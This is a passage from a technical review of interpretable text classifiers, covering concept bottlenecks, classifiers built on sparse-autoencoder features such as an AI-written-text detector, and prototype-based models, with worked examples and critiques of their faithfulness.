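Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake when concepts are missing. If the concept list doesn't include whether a customer will return, an accurate classifier has to get that information some other way. The proposed aim is "benign leakage", where the encoder's output has a part for the named concepts and a remainder $R$. The remainder should hold whatever the concepts leave out, so that $I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C)$. A concept's information about the label should stay in that concept's part, where an intervention can change it.

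To encourage this, training adds the label loss that results when every concept has its correct value:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}_Y\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\big)\big]$$

In this calculation, both restaurant reviews have a food score of exactly 1, so the readout can't use the score's decimals to tell them apart. Information about returning can reach the readout only through the remainder, and correcting the food score doesn't remove it from there.

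Espinosa Zarlenga tested the idea on the bird photographs using only 22 of the 112 concepts. An independently trained bottleneck model identified 47.6% of the birds correctly, compared with 73.3% for a hybrid model with the same 22 concepts, 500 unnamed numbers and a strong $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$ term. Both models predicted the concepts about equally well, and the hybrid became more accurate when given correct concept values. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of each species' five largest readout weights. Two independently trained models with different random starting points shared 4.5, while a hybrid trained without the $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$ term shared only 2.0 with the independent model.

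The results show that interventions can still work despite leakage, but they are weaker evidence that the hybrid is equally interpretable. Comparing only the five largest weights ignores the combined effect of hundreds of smaller ones. Both models also used the same 22 concepts, so the hybrid's extra 26 points must come largely from information outside those concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga concedes much of this. Some leaky models barely respond to interventions when concepts are missing, and the extra loss term doesn't guarantee that each concept's information stays in its own part. The usual measures may also fail to detect whether a model uses concepts as an expert would, and shortcuts and changes in the data remain legitimate concerns. Most importantly, the concept scores only partly explain a leaky model's predictions, though Espinosa Zarlenga considers a partial explanation of an accurate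 model more useful than one of an inaccurate model.

The comparison depends on the claim that, when concepts are missing, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either. This seems to confuse the prediction with the correct label. If a readout receives only clean yes-or-no answers about food and service, those answers and their weights fully explain how it gets from concepts to prediction, even when the prediction is wrong because they omit that the customer isn't coming back. The hybrid would probably label more of these reviews correctly, but a restaurant owner who disputed the result could check only the part of the calculation that uses named concepts.

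## Classifying from sparse autoencoder features

A concept bottleneck uses only the concepts someone thought to list. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, derives its list from a language model. It learns thousands of features that together describe the model's activations, the numbers a given layer computes for each token (a word or part of a word). People or other language models then name the features, and a classifier can add up their values as it would concept scores. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) also contrast SAEs with concept bottlenecks, saying that researchers using an SAE don't need to know in advance which concepts will be useful.

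### A large dictionary with few entries in use

The individual numbers in an activation are hard to label because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. An SAE rewrites them as a longer list in which almost every entry is zero. The reasoning is that a large collection of texts covers many concepts, but a single passage contains only a few.

For an activation $x$, the encoder computes the features $h$, and the decoder uses them to rebuild the activation:

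$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}h + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training adjusts both parts to minimise

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second is an L1 penalty on the features. Each feature has a direction, stored as a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active features. Training usually keeps every direction at length 1, because the SAE could otherwise avoid the penalty by shrinking the features and lengthening the directions.

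Suppose a model's activation for "cold" in the soup review is (1.2, 1.6), and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild the activation exactly from the first two directions, with features of 1.2 and 1.6, or from the third alone, with a feature of 2.0. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.28 for the pair and 0.20 for the single feature. This combination of numbers is therefore worth giving its own direction if it occurs often.

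The TopK variant replaces the penalty with a fixed limit. The encoder keeps the K largest features and sets the rest to zero. If the encoder measures how far the activation points in each direction, the values are 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. With K = 1, only the 2.0 remains, and the reconstruction is still exact. Developers choose the number of active features directly instead of adjusting $\lambda$ until the number is about right.

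### From features to a label

Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, use SAEs to classify texts as human-written or AI-written. Their pipeline has four steps:

1. Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google, reads the text and computes activations for every token at layers 7, 13, 17 and 22.
2. An SAE for each layer turns each token's activation into 16,384 features.
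3. For each feature, the pipeline keeps only the highest value that occurs anywhere in the text. This is called max pooling, and it leaves 65,536 numbers for the whole text.
4. A mask removes every feature without a reliable name, and a logistic regression with an L1 penalty computes the label from the rest.

If $h_{i,t}$ is feature $i$ at token $t$, $w_i$ its weight, and $m_i$ is 1 for a reliably named feature and 0 otherwise, then

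$$\text{score} = \beta + \sum_i w_i\, m_i \max_t h_{i,t}$$

A sentiment classifier could work the same way. If a "cold food" feature reaches 2.0 in the soup review and has a weight of −0.6, it contributes −1.2 to the score. A "kind staff" feature that reaches 1.5 and has a weight of +0.6 contributes +0.9. With a bias of +0.1, the score is again −0.2. The reader can also look up the token where each feature peaked. But max pooling ignores repetition, so if the peaks are equally high, the "cold food" feature contributes the same amount whether a review complains about cold food once or four times.

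### Naming the features and scoring the names

Naming 65,536 features by hand is impractical, so Dugan and colleagues use a Gemini language model. For each feature, they collect ten documents from across its range of activation, including some where it is inactive. They shorten each document to a passage around the token with the strongest activation and mark the tokens where the feature is active. Gemini then suggests a name of at most 20 words.

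To score the name, they give Gemini passages from 50 documents and ask it to guess, from the name alone, which band of activation each one came from. The score is the rank correlation between the guesses and the true bands, which is 1 if Gemini orders all the passages correctly and about 0 if the name doesn't help. With five passages from five different bands, swapping two neighbours gives a score of 0.9. The main version of the classifier excludes features that score below 0.7.

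A feature's name can score highly and still be too broad. Dugan and colleagues imagine a feature that responds to "Tom", but only after "Hello". If "Tom" never occurs without "Hello" in the documents, the name "the word Tom" gets a perfect score even though it omits the "Hello" condition. In an informal check, they had language models turn a sample of names into exact search patterns. About half of the patterns matched their features almost perfectly, and the others matched too much text, to varying degrees.

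### How well the detector works

Dugan and colleagues built three versions. The first uses Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs that others had trained on the ordinary Gemma model. The second trains these SAEs further on Gemma's activations for the detection texts, without changing Gemma. The third fine-tunes Gemma itself as a detector, then fits the SAEs to the fine-tuned model's activations.

The training data is COLING, a collection of human texts and texts from 41 language models. Its development set resembles the training texts, while its test set and the RAID benchmark come from different sources. The stylometric baseline is a logistic regression on more than 930 linguistic features, such as punctuation marks and parts of speech. The last three columns give the percentage of AI-written texts that a detector catches when it wrongly flags 5% of the human ones:

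| Detector | F1: COLING dev | F1: COLING test | F1: RAID | Caught: COLING dev | Caught: COLING test | Caught: RAID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stylometric baseline | 77.9 | 72.0 | 73.5 | 36.2 | 33.6 | 43.6 |
| Fine-tuned Gemma | 98.0 | 75.2 | 89.3 | 98.9 | 53.2 | 74.9 |
| Original SAEs, ordinary Gemma | 89.4 | 80.9 | 89.8 | 75.5 | 61.3 | 78.6 |
| Adapted SAEs, ordinary Gemma | 91.0 | 92.2 | 91.7 | 81.4 | 89.2 | 84.4 |
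| SAEs of fine-tuned Gemma | 96.8 | 75.4 | 93.2 | 96.7 | 49.1 | 64.5 |

The adapted SAEs score seven F1 points below the fine-tuned network on familiar kinds of text but 17 points above it on the COLING test set. They beat the stylometric baseline by a wide margin everywhere.

F1 scores don't fully show how much worse the readable detectors perform. At a university or journal, a false alarm means wrongly accusing a human author, so a detector has to work with few false alarms. When these are limited to 5%, the adapted SAEs miss 18.6% of the AI-written texts in the development set, while fine-tuned Gemma misses 1.1%. The SAEs fitted to fine-tuned Gemma roughly match its F1 scores but catch ten percentage points fewer AI-written texts on RAID. Boosted decision trees, which can respond to combinations of features, close most of the remaining gap between the two, so the network evidently uses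 some combinations that a plain sum of features can't express.

The mask also lowers the detection rate of the original SAEs. At the 5% limit, they catch 81.8% of the AI-written COLING test texts without the mask but only 61.3% with it, so features without a good name were helping to detect AI-written text. The adapted SAEs' detection rate on that test set does not fall with the mask.

### Why the ordinary model's features generalise better

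Fine-tuning trains Gemma to use whatever separates human from AI-written text in the training data, including patterns that don't hold elsewhere. Dugan and colleagues found that fine-tuned Gemma has far more features that strongly predict the label on familiar text than ordinary Gemma does, but on new text these features predict no better than ordinary Gemma's. The fine-tuned network's activations are also simpler, with an average token at layer 22 activating seven features, compared with 74 in the ordinary network.

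In ordinary Gemma, the detection labels affect only the weights of the logistic regression. Following Quaremba and colleagues (2026), Dugan and colleagues suggest that Gemma learned features of AI-written text during its original training, and that a weighted sum can easily separate them.

This hypothesis is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show whether the SAEs contribute to the advantage, because the main comparison omits a logistic regression on ordinary Gemma's raw activations. If that classifier did equally well on new text, the advantage would come from leaving Gemma unchanged. Training and test data also share some sources, such as arXiv and Wikipedia, so every detector could do worse on really unfamiliar text.

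### Reading the detector's reasons

One test document is a medical answer by Llama 3 about a newborn's blood results. The detector with adapted SAEs gives it a score of +2.14, an 89% probability of being AI-written. One feature contributes +2.10. It is named for the filler that language models use when they decline personal questions, but the document doesn't decline anything. The feature is active on "Please note that", among other places, so it probably responds to a broader kind of stock phrase.

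Without this feature, the score would be 0.04 and the probability 51%. This shows exactly how much the decision depends on the feature, but the feature's description is wrong, and someone contesting the decision would be arguing against that description. This version of the detector accepted only features with a name score above 0.85.

The list of reasons for a classification is also long. After masking, an average COLING document activates about 100 features of ordinary Gemma that have a non-zero weight. Dugan and colleagues' interface shows only the largest contributions, so the reader has to trust that the rest don't matter much.

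The names were more useful for auditing a second dataset, of academic peer reviews. Every detector trained on it was nearly perfect, so Dugan and colleagues suspected that something in the data made the task too easy. The features suggested that the cause was formatting. A feature for double colons after bold section headings was active in 11 human reviews and more than 54,000 reviews by GPT-4o. Another feature, for a closing bracket followed by a full stop or similar punctuation, was active in 45,779 human reviews and 30 AI-written ones. Dugan and colleagues would let whoever runs a detector decide whether it should use such quirks.

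They also rewrote texts to test whether the features' names were right, since deleting a feature's term from the sum can't show this. They gave Gemini a feature's description, asked it to remove only that property from a document, and compared the change in score with the feature's contribution. The rank correlation across features was 0.69 to 0.81 for peer reviews and 0.36 to 0.62 for COLING. Some of the most common COLING features respond to punctuation and the ends of sentences, which Gemini can rarely remove without changing the meaning.

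In another test, Gemini received a list of the features behind a detector's decision and tried to make the text pass as human. After three rounds, at least 60% of AI-written documents passed in most settings, compared with at most 8.7% when Gemini was simply asked to make the text sound more human. The exception was the adapted SAEs on peer reviews, where about 20% passed because the evidence is spread over about 150 features. Dugan and colleagues take the high success rates as a sign that the lists are fairly complete. The lists would also help anyone trying to evade the detector.

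### Shaping the features for the task

Most of the features in an SAE trained only to reconstruct activations may be irrelevant to the label. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues, 2025) presents ClassifSAE, which trains a TopK SAE together with a small classifier that receives only some of the SAE's features. The classifier learns to reproduce the labels predicted by an existing language model, including its mistakes. This concentrates the information relevant to the label in the features the classifier receives, while the others help with reconstruction. The SAE needs only one activation per text, from the token where the language model gathers information about the whole sentence.

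An extra penalty stops features from being active all the time. If the permitted rate is 10% and a training batch contains 100 sentences, a feature's ten strongest activations are not penalized, and the penalty is the total size of the others. A feature that is active in 14 sentences, with its four weakest activations at 0.2 each, adds 0.8 to the penalty.

Le Bail and colleagues extracted 20 concepts from each of seven language models, on four tasks: news topics, film reviews, offensive tweets and the sentiment of tweets. The table shows averages over the tasks for two of the models. "Labels kept" is the percentage of predictions that stay the same when the reconstruction from the concepts replaces the real activation. "Labels flipped" is how often removing an active concept changes the label. "Similarity" is the similarity between sentences that activate the same concept, as measured by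 a separate sentence encoder. HI-Concept is an earlier method whose training directly rewards concepts that influence the prediction.

| Method | BERT: labels kept (%) | Labels flipped (%) | Similarity | Llama 3.1 8B: labels kept (%) | Labels flipped (%) | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain TopK SAE | 97.4 | 2.0 | 0.31 | 88.9 | 16.0 | 0.07 |
| HI-Concept | 99.3 | 29.7 | 0.18 | 98.3 | 7.3 | 0.10 |
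| ClassifSAE | 97.7 | 9.9 | 0.45 | 96.4 | 17.6 | 0.37 |

ClassifSAE's concepts are more coherent by this measure than those of a plain SAE, and they affect the label more. However, a feature that activates on similar sentences may not match a concept that people can name. For example, reports on football matches resemble each other in dozens of ways, any of which could activate the feature.

ClassifSAE is also a method for explaining a finished classifier. Le Bail and colleagues call SAEs a post-hoc technique, and in ClassifSAE the language model computes its label without them. A developer could permanently insert the reconstruction into the network, which would change 2% to 4% of the labels in these two cases. The model would then use the concepts to compute its label, but in Llama another transformer block would still process them before the output.

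Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *ClasSAE*, go further and classify directly from the features. They have tested the method on images, not on text. During training, the model learns a table that assigns each feature to one or more classes. Its score for a class is the share of active features assigned to that class, regardless of how strongly each feature is active. If a review activated eight features, six of them assigned to "negative" and three to "positive" (one belongs to both), the scores would be 0.75 and 0.375, and the label would be "negative".

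On ImageNet photographs in 1,000 categories, the best class-aligned SAE classified 79.9% correctly without a separate classifier. An ordinary L1 SAE reached 76.0% using a table of features and classes computed after training. The class-aligned SAE explained 86.4% of the variance in the activations, versus 89.9% for the ordinary one, so fitting the features to the classes made reconstruction less accurate.

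The table of classes is a weak explanation. It lists the categories that a feature supports but not what the feature detects, so the reason for the label "negative" would be that most active features are "negative" features. In the best version, an average image also activated 444 features. Because the labels shape the features during training, naming a feature after a concept later risks leakage.

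### No more accurate than an ordinary probe

A linear probe can also classify a language model's activations directly. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared the two approaches on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or a tweet expresses happiness. They used Gemma-2-9B's activations for the last token of each text. For the SAE probe, they chose the 16 or 128 features whose averages differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty. The competing methods, applied to the raw activations, included logistic regression, nearest neighbours, boosted trees and small neural networks.

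For each task, Kantamneni and colleagues selected the method with the best validation score and measured it on the test data, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. Selecting on the test data would have favoured the larger set of candidates. With plenty of balanced data, the procedure selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance was slightly lower than without SAE probes. Adding SAE probes also didn't help on average when training examples were scarce, when one class was rare or when some labels were wrong, although the researchers had expected readable features to be an advantage in these conditions.

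SAE probes also often did worse than logistic regression on eight tasks in which the test texts differed from the training texts, for instance by being in another language. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". The top eight features included one for mentions of living rooms and one for materials used in scientific experiments. A language model ranked the features by how relevant their names were, and keeping only the highest-ranked one improved the probe on the altered texts. The names therefore helped remove a misleading feature, though on another task Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that all eight features were needed.

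These results cast doubt on whether the SAEs made Dugan and colleagues' detector robust. Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE features with raw activations from the same unmodified model, a comparison missing from the detector's main results. But their probes used only the last token, while the detector uses each feature's peak value over the whole text. Detecting AI-written text may also be an exception among the tasks.

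Peng and colleagues think the lack of an accuracy gain is to be expected, because an SAE loses some information when it converts an activation into features, so a classifier trained on those features has less to work with. They argue that SAEs are mainly useful for discovering concepts that nobody specified in advance. Movva and colleagues (2025), for example, used one to find properties of reviews that predict restaurant ratings, and found that mentioning food safety predicts a lower rating. A probe on raw activations could predict the rating but wouldn't produce that description. Dugan and colleagues also regard interpretability, not accuracy, as the main benefit of classifiers built on SAE features.

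The reply is a good reason to choose readable features when accuracy is equal. It doesn't justify every use of them, because simpler methods offer some of the same benefits. Kantamneni and colleagues first thought that SAEs were good at exposing misleading patterns and labelling errors in datasets, but then got similar results with simple methods without SAEs.

### Does this count as interpretable by design?

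Whether SAE features explain a label depends on whether the classifier uses them to produce it. In Dugan and colleagues' detector, the label is a weighted sum of the features, so changing a feature changes the score by a known amount, as Gao and colleagues' criterion requires. By contrast, *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) trains an SAE on a finished BERT news classifier and ranks its 6,144 features by how often they accompany a particular prediction or error. The ranking can show which features are often active when BERT mistakes technology news for business news. But BERT doesn't use the SAE, and a feature that accompanies a mistake needn't have caused it.

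Even in the detector, the explanation is exact only for the later steps. A language model with about two billion parameters computes the activations, and the encoder learns its weights from those activations rather than from anyone's definition of a concept. A feature that peaks at "cold" may depend on words several sentences away. When users of Kerrigan and colleagues' tool copied a highlighted passage and tested it by itself, the feature didn't always respond as it had in the full article.

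Another training run could also produce a different dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on identical data in identical order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs to make the paired directions as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction both gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction).

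Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on a small language model, Pythia 160M, shared only 42% of their features, and larger SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on the small model, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty shared a larger fraction of their features than TopK SAEs did, and larger SAEs shared a smaller fraction than smaller ones.

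Unshared features had worse names on average, but some had very good ones. A feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases had a name score of 0.87, yet its closest match in the other SAE had almost nothing in common with it. Requiring a minimum name score therefore doesn't ensure that a feature would appear again in another SAE. Two developers could train equally accurate classifiers on the same data and give a restaurant owner different reasons for the same label, even if the arithmetic behind both explanations was exact.

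The disagreement may affect predictions less than these percentages suggest. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in an independently trained SAE. The stable features carried most of the information relevant to reconstruction and prediction, while unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns. Groups of unstable features could still cover the same part of the activations in every run. For example, one SAE might divide complaints into cold food and slow service, and another into mild and angry complaints, but both would describe roughly the same reviews.

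A developer could therefore train several SAEs and classify only from features that reappear, which should make the classifier's reasons more repeatable. Several of the strongest features in Dugan and colleagues' detector are superficial patterns, such as the word "thorough" or an opening square bracket in a list. Their SAEs all start from the same released set, so their experiments don't show whether SAEs trained from scratch would find these features again.

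## Classifying by similarity to stored examples

Names for concepts and features can be wrong, as Dugan and colleagues' detector showed. A classifier can avoid using them by comparing a new text with stored texts and presenting the closest ones as its explanation. The nearest-neighbour method compares the new text with the whole training set and copies the label of the most similar texts. A prototype classifier learns a much smaller set of reference points, called prototypes, and computes the label only from how similar the new text is to each. SelfExplain, by contrast, retrieves training phrases but doesn't use them to compute its label.

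### Three prototypes and the soup review

Ming, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes*, brought the idea from images to text and other sequences with a model called ProSeNet. A recurrent network turns the text into an embedding $e$, and each prototype $p_i$ is a point in the same space. The model computes

$$a_i = \exp\big(-\lVert e - p_i \rVert^2\big), \qquad \text{score}_c = \sum_i w_{c,i}\, a_i$$

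where $a_i$ is the similarity to prototype $i$, from almost 0 (very different) to 1 (identical), and $w_{c,i}$ is that prototype's weight for class $c$. A softmax function then converts the class scores into probabilities. The weights can't be negative, so resembling a prototype only ever counts in favour of a class.

Suppose a model has three prototypes, with invented distances and weights. For "The soup was cold but the waiter was kind", it computes:

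| Prototype | Squared distance | Similarity | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The steak was cold" | 0.22 | 0.80 | 2.0 (negative) | 1.60 |
| "Such kind staff" | 0.51 | 0.60 | 1.8 (positive) | 1.08 |
| "Great soup, great service" | 1.61 | 0.20 | 1.6 (positive) | 0.32 |

The negative class scores 1.60 and the positive class 1.40, so the probability of "positive" is 0.45. Deleting "Great soup, great service" would lower it to 0.37. The model therefore meets Gao and colleagues' criterion, and every step after the embedding is exact.

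### Keeping prototypes distinct and close to real texts

With the classification loss alone, several prototypes could end up in almost the same place, or far from any real text. ProSeNet's training objective therefore has three terms that control where they go:

$$R_d = \sum_{i<j} \max\big(0,\, d_{\min} - \lVert p_i - p_j \rVert\big)^2, \qquad R_c = \sum_x \min_i \lVert e_x - p_i \rVert^2, \qquad R_e = \sum_i \min_x \lVert p_i - e_x \rVert^2$$

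The diversity term $R_d$ penalises prototypes that are closer together than $d_{\min}$. If $d_{\min}$ is 1, two prototypes at a distance of 0.4 add 0.36 to the loss, and two at a distance of 0.9 add only 0.01. The clustering term $R_c$ draws every training text $x$ towards its closest prototype, and the evidence term $R_e$ draws every prototype towards its closest training text. An L1 penalty on the weights reduces the number of prototypes that matter for each class.

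Even with these terms, a learned prototype is a list of numbers that may not match any text. Every four passes through the training data, Ming and colleagues replace each prototype with the embedding of the nearest training text. Suppose a learned vector has a squared distance of 0.30 from the soup review, and the text nearest to that vector is "The steak was cold", which has a squared distance of 0.22 from the soup review. The replacement raises the prototype's contribution from 1.48 to 1.60. More importantly, the model now calculates similarity to the steak review shown in the explanation, rather than to a learned vector near it.

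Whole reviews often contain irrelevant words, so a search procedure also tries deleting words from the nearest texts and keeps the shortened version whose embedding is closest to the learned vector. On Yelp restaurant reviews, this cut the average prototype from 20.1 to 15.1 words without a significant change in accuracy. Accuracy on these reviews rose quickly as prototypes were added, then levelled off at about 40. A person could read 40 short reviews in a few minutes and get an overview of the whole model.

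### Prototypes on top of transformers

*ProtoTEx* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) replaced the recurrent network with BART-large, a pretrained transformer, and used 20 prototypes to detect propaganda in sentences from news articles. Propaganda has recognisable forms, such as exaggeration and name-calling, but the other sentences have in common only that they lack these forms, so ProtoTEx uses a single "negative" prototype for all of them.

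Its training alternates between moving the prototypes towards the encoded texts and adjusting the encoder and readout while the prototypes stay fixed. The negative prototype and this alternation together raised macro F1 from 0.62 to 0.69. Normalising the distances raised it to 0.75 and made the prototypes more varied. When Das and colleagues listed the five training texts closest to each of the 20 prototypes, the 100 entries included only 17 different texts without normalisation and 88 with it.

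However, the negative prototype is a poor explanation. In the validation data, it was the closest prototype to every sentence without propaganda, so the main reason for the label "not propaganda" is always the same.

Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2023), in *Proto-lm*, give each class the same number of prototypes and use the correct labels to arrange them. For a training text with embedding $S$, they add the losses

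$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{coh}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{p \in F} \lVert S - p \rVert^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{sep}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{p \in N} \lVert S - p \rVert^2$$

where $F$ contains the $K$ farthest prototypes of the text's own class and $N$ the $K$ nearest prototypes of other classes. The cohesion loss pulls the text and the prototypes of its class together, and the separation loss pushes it away from the rest. If the soup review has the label "negative" and $K$ is 1, the cohesion loss is 0.22, from "The steak was cold", and the separation loss is −0.51, from "Such kind staff".

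A larger $K$ slightly improved accuracy, but fewer prototypes had a unique nearest training text. This is a drawback because ten prototypes that share the same nearest review explain no more than one does.

Proto-lm also needs far more prototypes than the earlier models. With RoBERTa-large as the encoder, accuracy generally rose until there were about 1,000. Xie and colleagues note that this is close to the 1,024 numbers in the encoder's embedding. Distances to three landmarks are enough to fix a location on a flat map, and a space of 1,024 dimensions takes 1,025 landmarks. A thousand similarities therefore preserve nearly all the information in the embedding, whatever the prototypes are. Bottlenecks made of random words stay accurate for a similar reason, so Proto-lm's accuracy is weak evidence that its prototypes are meaningful.

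ProtoTEx and Proto-lm both display the training texts nearest to each prototype vector. Neither replaces the vector with a real example, so the displayed text only approximates what the model used.

### Matching parts of a sentence

A whole-text embedding represents everything a review discusses, such as the soup and the waiter, as a single point. *ProtoSiTex* (Nareti, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) instead splits sentences at punctuation marks such as commas and semicolons and matches each piece separately. The model is for texts with several correct labels, such as a hotel review that discusses both food and price.

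If the soup review had a comma before "but", ProtoSiTex would handle it as follows:

1. RoBERTa-large encodes "The soup was cold" and "but the waiter was kind" as two embeddings.
2. The model assigns each piece to the prototype whose direction is most similar, perhaps one about food and one about staff.
3. An attention layer combines information from all the pieces into a new vector for each prototype, and a small neural network turns that vector into label scores.
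4. Each piece receives the label scores of its prototype. The model adds them up within each sentence and then over the whole text, capping every total at 1.

Training alternates between arranging the prototypes and predicting labels for prototypes, sentences and whole documents. The arrangement phase rewards close matches between pieces of text and prototypes, and penalises prototypes that point in similar directions.

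The reader can trace a label back to a piece of text and its prototype. But a prototype's label scores come from a neural network and depend on the whole review, whereas in ProSeNet each prototype has a fixed weight for each label. Nareti and colleagues therefore call the model "semi-interpretable". Because the model adds up scores across sentences, a long review can also acquire a label that no single sentence supports. For example, five sentences that each give "pricing" a score of 0.2 produce a total of 1. Nareti and colleagues found that strong local cues can outweigh the rest of a document and produce the wrong label, even when the individual matches are right.

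### Accuracy against the same encoder without prototypes

The table compares each model with an ordinary classifier built on the same encoder. The figures are accuracy in per cent, except for propaganda and hotel reviews, where they are macro F1. The MNLI task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

| Model | Encoder | Dataset | With prototypes | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProSeNet | LSTM (a recurrent network) | Yelp, positive or negative | 95.5 | 95.6 |
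| ProSeNet | LSTM | Yelp, one to five stars | 60.7 | 60.7 |
| ProtoTEx | BART-large | Propaganda | 75 | 75 |
| Proto-lm | RoBERTa-large | SST-2 | 96.5 | 96.4 |
| Proto-lm | RoBERTa-large | MNLI | 90.1 | 90.2 |
| Proto-lm | RoBERTa-large | IMDB | 95.8 | 95.6 |
| ProtoSiTex | RoBERTa-large | IMDB | 96.6 | 96.3 |
| ProtoSiTex | RoBERTa-large | Tweets, four emotions | 84.2 | 83.2 |
| ProtoSiTex | RoBERTa-large | Hotel reviews, eight aspects | 87.2 | 87.2 |

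Prototypes barely reduce accuracy on these tasks. The small gains in accuracy are less certain, because Proto-lm takes most of its comparison figures from earlier publications, while its own results follow an extensive search for the best settings. Learning prototypes works better than looking up similar texts. On propaganda, a nearest-neighbour classifier using BART-large scored 67.

Nareti and colleagues also reran the three earlier models on their own datasets and report that ProtoSiTex performed much better. The reruns are poor baselines, because none of the three models exceeded 50% balanced accuracy on the hotel reviews, which is what guessing would achieve, and Proto-lm classified only 22% of the tweets correctly. ProtoSiTex's near-tie with RoBERTa-large is more informative.

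### Why two texts count as alike

The explanation for the soup review is based on a similarity of 0.80 to "The steak was cold". A reader will probably assume the cold food makes the two texts alike, but the encoder might have responded to their matching sentence structure or to a pattern people wouldn't notice. The similarity score doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that Proto-lm can be no more interpretable than the language model it is built on.

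Training can also make similarity depend on the label more than on the content. Proto-lm's separation loss pushes the soup review away from "Such kind staff" because that prototype belongs to the positive class, even though the waiter was kind. In an extreme case, the encoder could map all negative reviews to one point. A complaint about parking would then be as similar to "The steak was cold" as the soup review is, and the explanation would only repeat the label. CB-LLM's correction of concept scores has the same flaw.

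Ming and colleagues tested whether the model's measure of similarity between texts matches people's judgments. Participants saw a Yelp review and three prototypes, one that the model ranked closest and two picked at random, and chose the one with the most similar sentiment. The model's closest prototype was the most popular answer on 61.8% of the questions, while individual participants chose the most popular answer 66.7% of the time. Random guessing would give 33%.

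The model was therefore nearly as good as a typical participant at predicting the majority's choice, but the test inflates both scores. The results exclude both questions where most people chose "none of the above" and participants who agreed with the majority less than half the time. The random alternatives were also easier to rule out than close competitors would have been. Agreement about which text is most similar in sentiment doesn't show that the same reason explains the model's choice and the participants' choice.

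ProSeNet lets people repair bad prototypes by hand, and editing a prototype's text requires no knowledge of neural networks. After the first test, Ming and colleagues replaced 13 prototypes that were misleading or unrepresentative, deleted five whose neighbouring texts had inconsistent sentiment, and trained the model further with the edited prototypes held fixed. In a second test, the model matched the majority 68.2% of the time and participants did so 69.8% of the time, while the model's accuracy was practically unchanged. Some improvement was to be expected, because the edits targeted prototypes that had failed in the first test.

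Most research on this problem concerns images. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) surveys 53 papers on models that compare parts of an input with prototypes, only two of which are about text. It cites an experiment in which people's judgments of similarity clearly differed from those of image models. It also reports that different training runs produce different prototypes, much as they produce different sparse autoencoder features.

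Several of the fixes in the survey could also work for text. One is to show several examples for each prototype, so the reader can look for what they share. ProtoSiTex does something similar by having the language model Gemini summarise the training excerpts closest to each prototype. But the classifier doesn't use the summary, so the summary can be wrong without affecting the label.

Another proposal is to change one property of the input and check whether the prototype still matches. If changing "cold" to "hot" in the soup review hardly affects its similarity to "The steak was cold", the temperature of the food wasn't the reason for the match. This tests the encoder itself, but only for one possible reason at a time. Elhadri and colleagues also suggest attaching named concepts to prototypes, which would bring back the question of whether the names are right.

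### Prototypes fitted afterwards to a language model

A prototype model can also serve as a post-hoc explanation of another model. *Learning to Explain* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2025) presents ProtoSurE, which learns to reproduce the labels that a large language model assigns, including its mistakes. It compares each sentence of a text with its prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities. In the paper's example, a sentence about a spotless room in a hotel review has a similarity of 0.92 to a cleanliness prototype with a weight of 0.95, which adds 0.87 to the positive score. Sentences about the staff and the breakfast add 0.70 and 0.45, for a total of 2.02.

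This explanation looks just like one from ProSeNet, and it is exact for ProtoSurE's own label. But the language model produced its label without these prototypes, and setting the cleanliness weight to zero would not change the language model's label. Across four language models and four datasets, ProtoSurE agreed with the language model on an average of 89.6% of texts, so for about one text in ten it explains a different label from the one the language model gave.

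To follow the language model more closely, ProtoSurE also uses word-importance scores from another post-hoc method. Wei and colleagues compared it with SHAP, integrated gradients and two similar methods on six faithfulness measures, including comprehensiveness and sufficiency. These measures test whether the sentences ranked highly in an explanation affect the language model's output. ProtoSurE had the best average rank, 1.55, ahead of integrated gradients at 2.46, so it evidently identifies such sentences well. But its explanation also includes the claim that the sentence about the room mattered because it resembled a prototype about cleanliness. We can't test that claim by removing the sentence, because the language model might have relied on the sentence for a different reason.

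## Whether the explanations help people decide

Suppose an email filter labels a message as fraudulent and gives its reasons. Those reasons may convince the recipient, help them predict how the filter will label other emails, or help them decide correctly whether to trust the message. Researchers have measured all three effects, and a good result on one often doesn't carry over to the others.

### Liking an explanation and predicting the model

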